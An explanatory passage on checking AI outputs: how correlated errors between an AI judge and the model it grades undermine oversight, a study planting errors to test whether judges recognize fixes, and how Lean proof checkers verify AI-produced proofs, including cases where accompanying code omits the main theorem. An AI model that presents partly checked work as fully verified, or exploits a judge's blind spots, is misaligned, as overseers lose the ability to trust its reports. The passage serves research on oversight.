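An AI assistant can catch a model's mistake only if it doesn't make the same one. Developers train many models on similar text, and sometimes train one model on another's outputs, so the assistant and the model may share errors. If the Riemann hypothesis were proved after both were trained, the assistant would confirm the model's outdated answer that it is still open. The rater would think they had a second opinion, though both answers came from the same old text.

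Shi and colleagues measured how closely such errors overlap, using a correlation that is 0 when two judges' errors are unrelated and 1 when the judges are wrong on exactly the same items. The correlation was 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini, and 0.41 between a model and people. Two judges who are each wrong on 20 percent of items would both be wrong on 4 percent if their errors were independent, on about 10.6 percent with a correlation of 0.41, and on about 13.6 percent with a correlation of 0.60. A person is therefore a somewhat better second judge than another model of equal accuracy, but the person's errors are still far from independent of the first model's.

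Users' comments may contain information that a model doesn't have. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult questions. One error changed a command to delete inactive accounts from a database into a command to delete every account. Two models then revised the answers, with and without a comment explaining how to fix the error. The researchers repeated the test with users' comments from real conversations.

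A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two revisions without seeing the comment. The last column of the table covers only cases where the revision with feedback fixed the problem and the other didn't, so the judge should always have chosen the one with feedback. A tie counts as a failure.

| Revising model and type of error | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the fixed answer |
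|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 49% | 81% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real conversations | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B, real conversations | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The judge did well on the planted errors that Qwen3-8B, a small model, failed on, but poorly on those that Gemini 3 Flash failed on, whose abilities are closer to the judge's. The researchers tested this pattern directly by having Gemini 3 Flash judge Qwen's revisions. Gemini chose the fixed answer 87.7 percent of the time when it had fixed the same error without help, and 72.2 percent when it had needed feedback. This is evidence of circularity, because the judge was worse at recognizing fixes that it couldn't have made alone.

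The results for planted errors are more reliable than those for real conversations. The AI that judged whether each revision had fixed the problem agreed well with a human annotator on planted errors but only weakly on real conversations. But the model that inserted the errors also wrote the comments on them, and it described the exact fix, which most users could not do.

Users can also be out of date. Someone might answer a correct report of the Riemann proof with "No, that's still unsolved." The researchers kept only the real comments that should apply to everyone who asks the same question, but such a comment can still be false. To escape the circle, a developer needs evidence that comes from neither model's memory, such as a current source, an experimental result, or a proof that a program can check.

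### Checking a proof without understanding it

A formal proof spells out every step in enough detail for a computer to check it against the basic rules of logic (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Each step has to follow from an axiom, a definition or something already proved. Lean's kernel, which checks the steps, uses no information about why the theorem matters or how anyone found the proof. It rejects a false step however persuasive the step looks, so it avoids the weakness of the hurried raters in the study by Wen and colleagues.

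Formal proofs used to take too much work for everyday use. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years to write and ran to about 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

The Lean and Mathlib communities checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis repeatedly and with more than one program. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. The proof checkers then ran on an exported copy, so that any malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. These precautions make sense because Lean has had a bug that could have let it accept a false proof.

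Outsiders can repeat the checks. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes running them on computers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel checked about 1.5 million definitions and theorems and found no errors.

Anthropic's model Claude helped find the proof, and Rubinstein ran the checks with Claude Code, a programming tool built on the same model. The result doesn't depend on Claude's opinion, so this use of Claude avoids the circularity problem. If Claude had misunderstood number theory, the kernels would have rejected the faulty step, and anyone can rerun Rubinstein's scripts to confirm that the checks took place.

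A checked proof doesn't go out of date either, because a theorem that follows from the axioms today will still follow from them in ten years.

### What people still have to read

A proof checker guarantees that the theorem written in the code follows from the axioms. It can't guarantee that the code means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, and states that

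aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

has no solution when *n* is 3 or more. A beginner might write this in Lean for all "natural numbers". But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false.

Nobody could prove that version, so the mistake would become apparent. Making the statement too easy to prove would be worse. Suppose the code covers only cases where *n* is both at least 3 and less than 3. No such number exists, so the statement is automatically true. Lean would accept a short proof of it, and a person would have to notice that it isn't Fermat's theorem.

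The people who vetted the Riemann hypothesis had relatively little to read, because Mathlib already had a formal statement of it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described how that statement was written, before anyone had a proof. Other theorems need far more definitions. In 2026 the company Axiom released a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. According to Xena, the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, most of them written by AI. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones.

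Without a checker, an error in the argument itself can go unnoticed. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them less than 24 hours later because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three came with Lean code. If OpenAI had written the arguments in Lean, the proofs would have failed at the faulty step.

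About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but the code did not always cover the main result. Among 290 theorems with code, Xena counts about 38 cases where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that has been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything. But a rater who marks a paper's main theorem as checked because the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily be wrong.

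A rater could avoid this by asking four questions, based on the criteria the Lean and Mathlib communities applied to the Riemann proof. Does the formal statement match the claim? Does the code compile? Does it prove that exact statement? Do independent checkers accept the proof? Programs can check the last three, but someone who knows the subject has to judge the first.

### Solved but not yet understood

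A checked proof establishes that a theorem is true, but it may not help anyone understand why. When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Riemann proof, they said they looked forward to work explaining its new ideas. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that mathematicians who advise OpenAI called its October manuscripts "the beginning, not the completion".

The Riemann proof shows that mathematicians can know a proof is correct before they fully understand it. They knew it was correct within a day of its release. The next day, Rubinstein posted a 265-page draft, written with the help of three AI systems, that tries to explain the proof in ordinary mathematical language. The draft reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but doesn't fully prove any of them, so readers still have to get parts of the argument from the Lean code.

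Raters judge explanations as well as results. When a model explains why the proof works, Lean can confirm the theorem but can't check whether the explanation is accurate or leaves out the main idea. Only someone who understands the proof can judge that, and there may be few such people until mathematicians have worked through it.

Most of what raters judge has no checker. A program can check a result only if someone can state exactly what would make it correct. The three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues couldn't agree on what a good response to a distressed person should contain, so nobody could write that statement. Questions about the world are hard to check for a different reason. No axiom implies that India has more people than China, so someone has to count. Computer programs fall in between. Tests can check how a program behaves in particular cases, but it may still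 fail in a case that nobody tested.

Developers can give a program the parts of a judgment that it can settle. Jain and colleagues' assistant guaranteed that each quotation it showed appeared word for word on its source web page. It also warned raters that the page might be untrustworthy or irrelevant. The raters could then concentrate on whether the source was reliable and recent enough to settle the question, instead of checking the wording.
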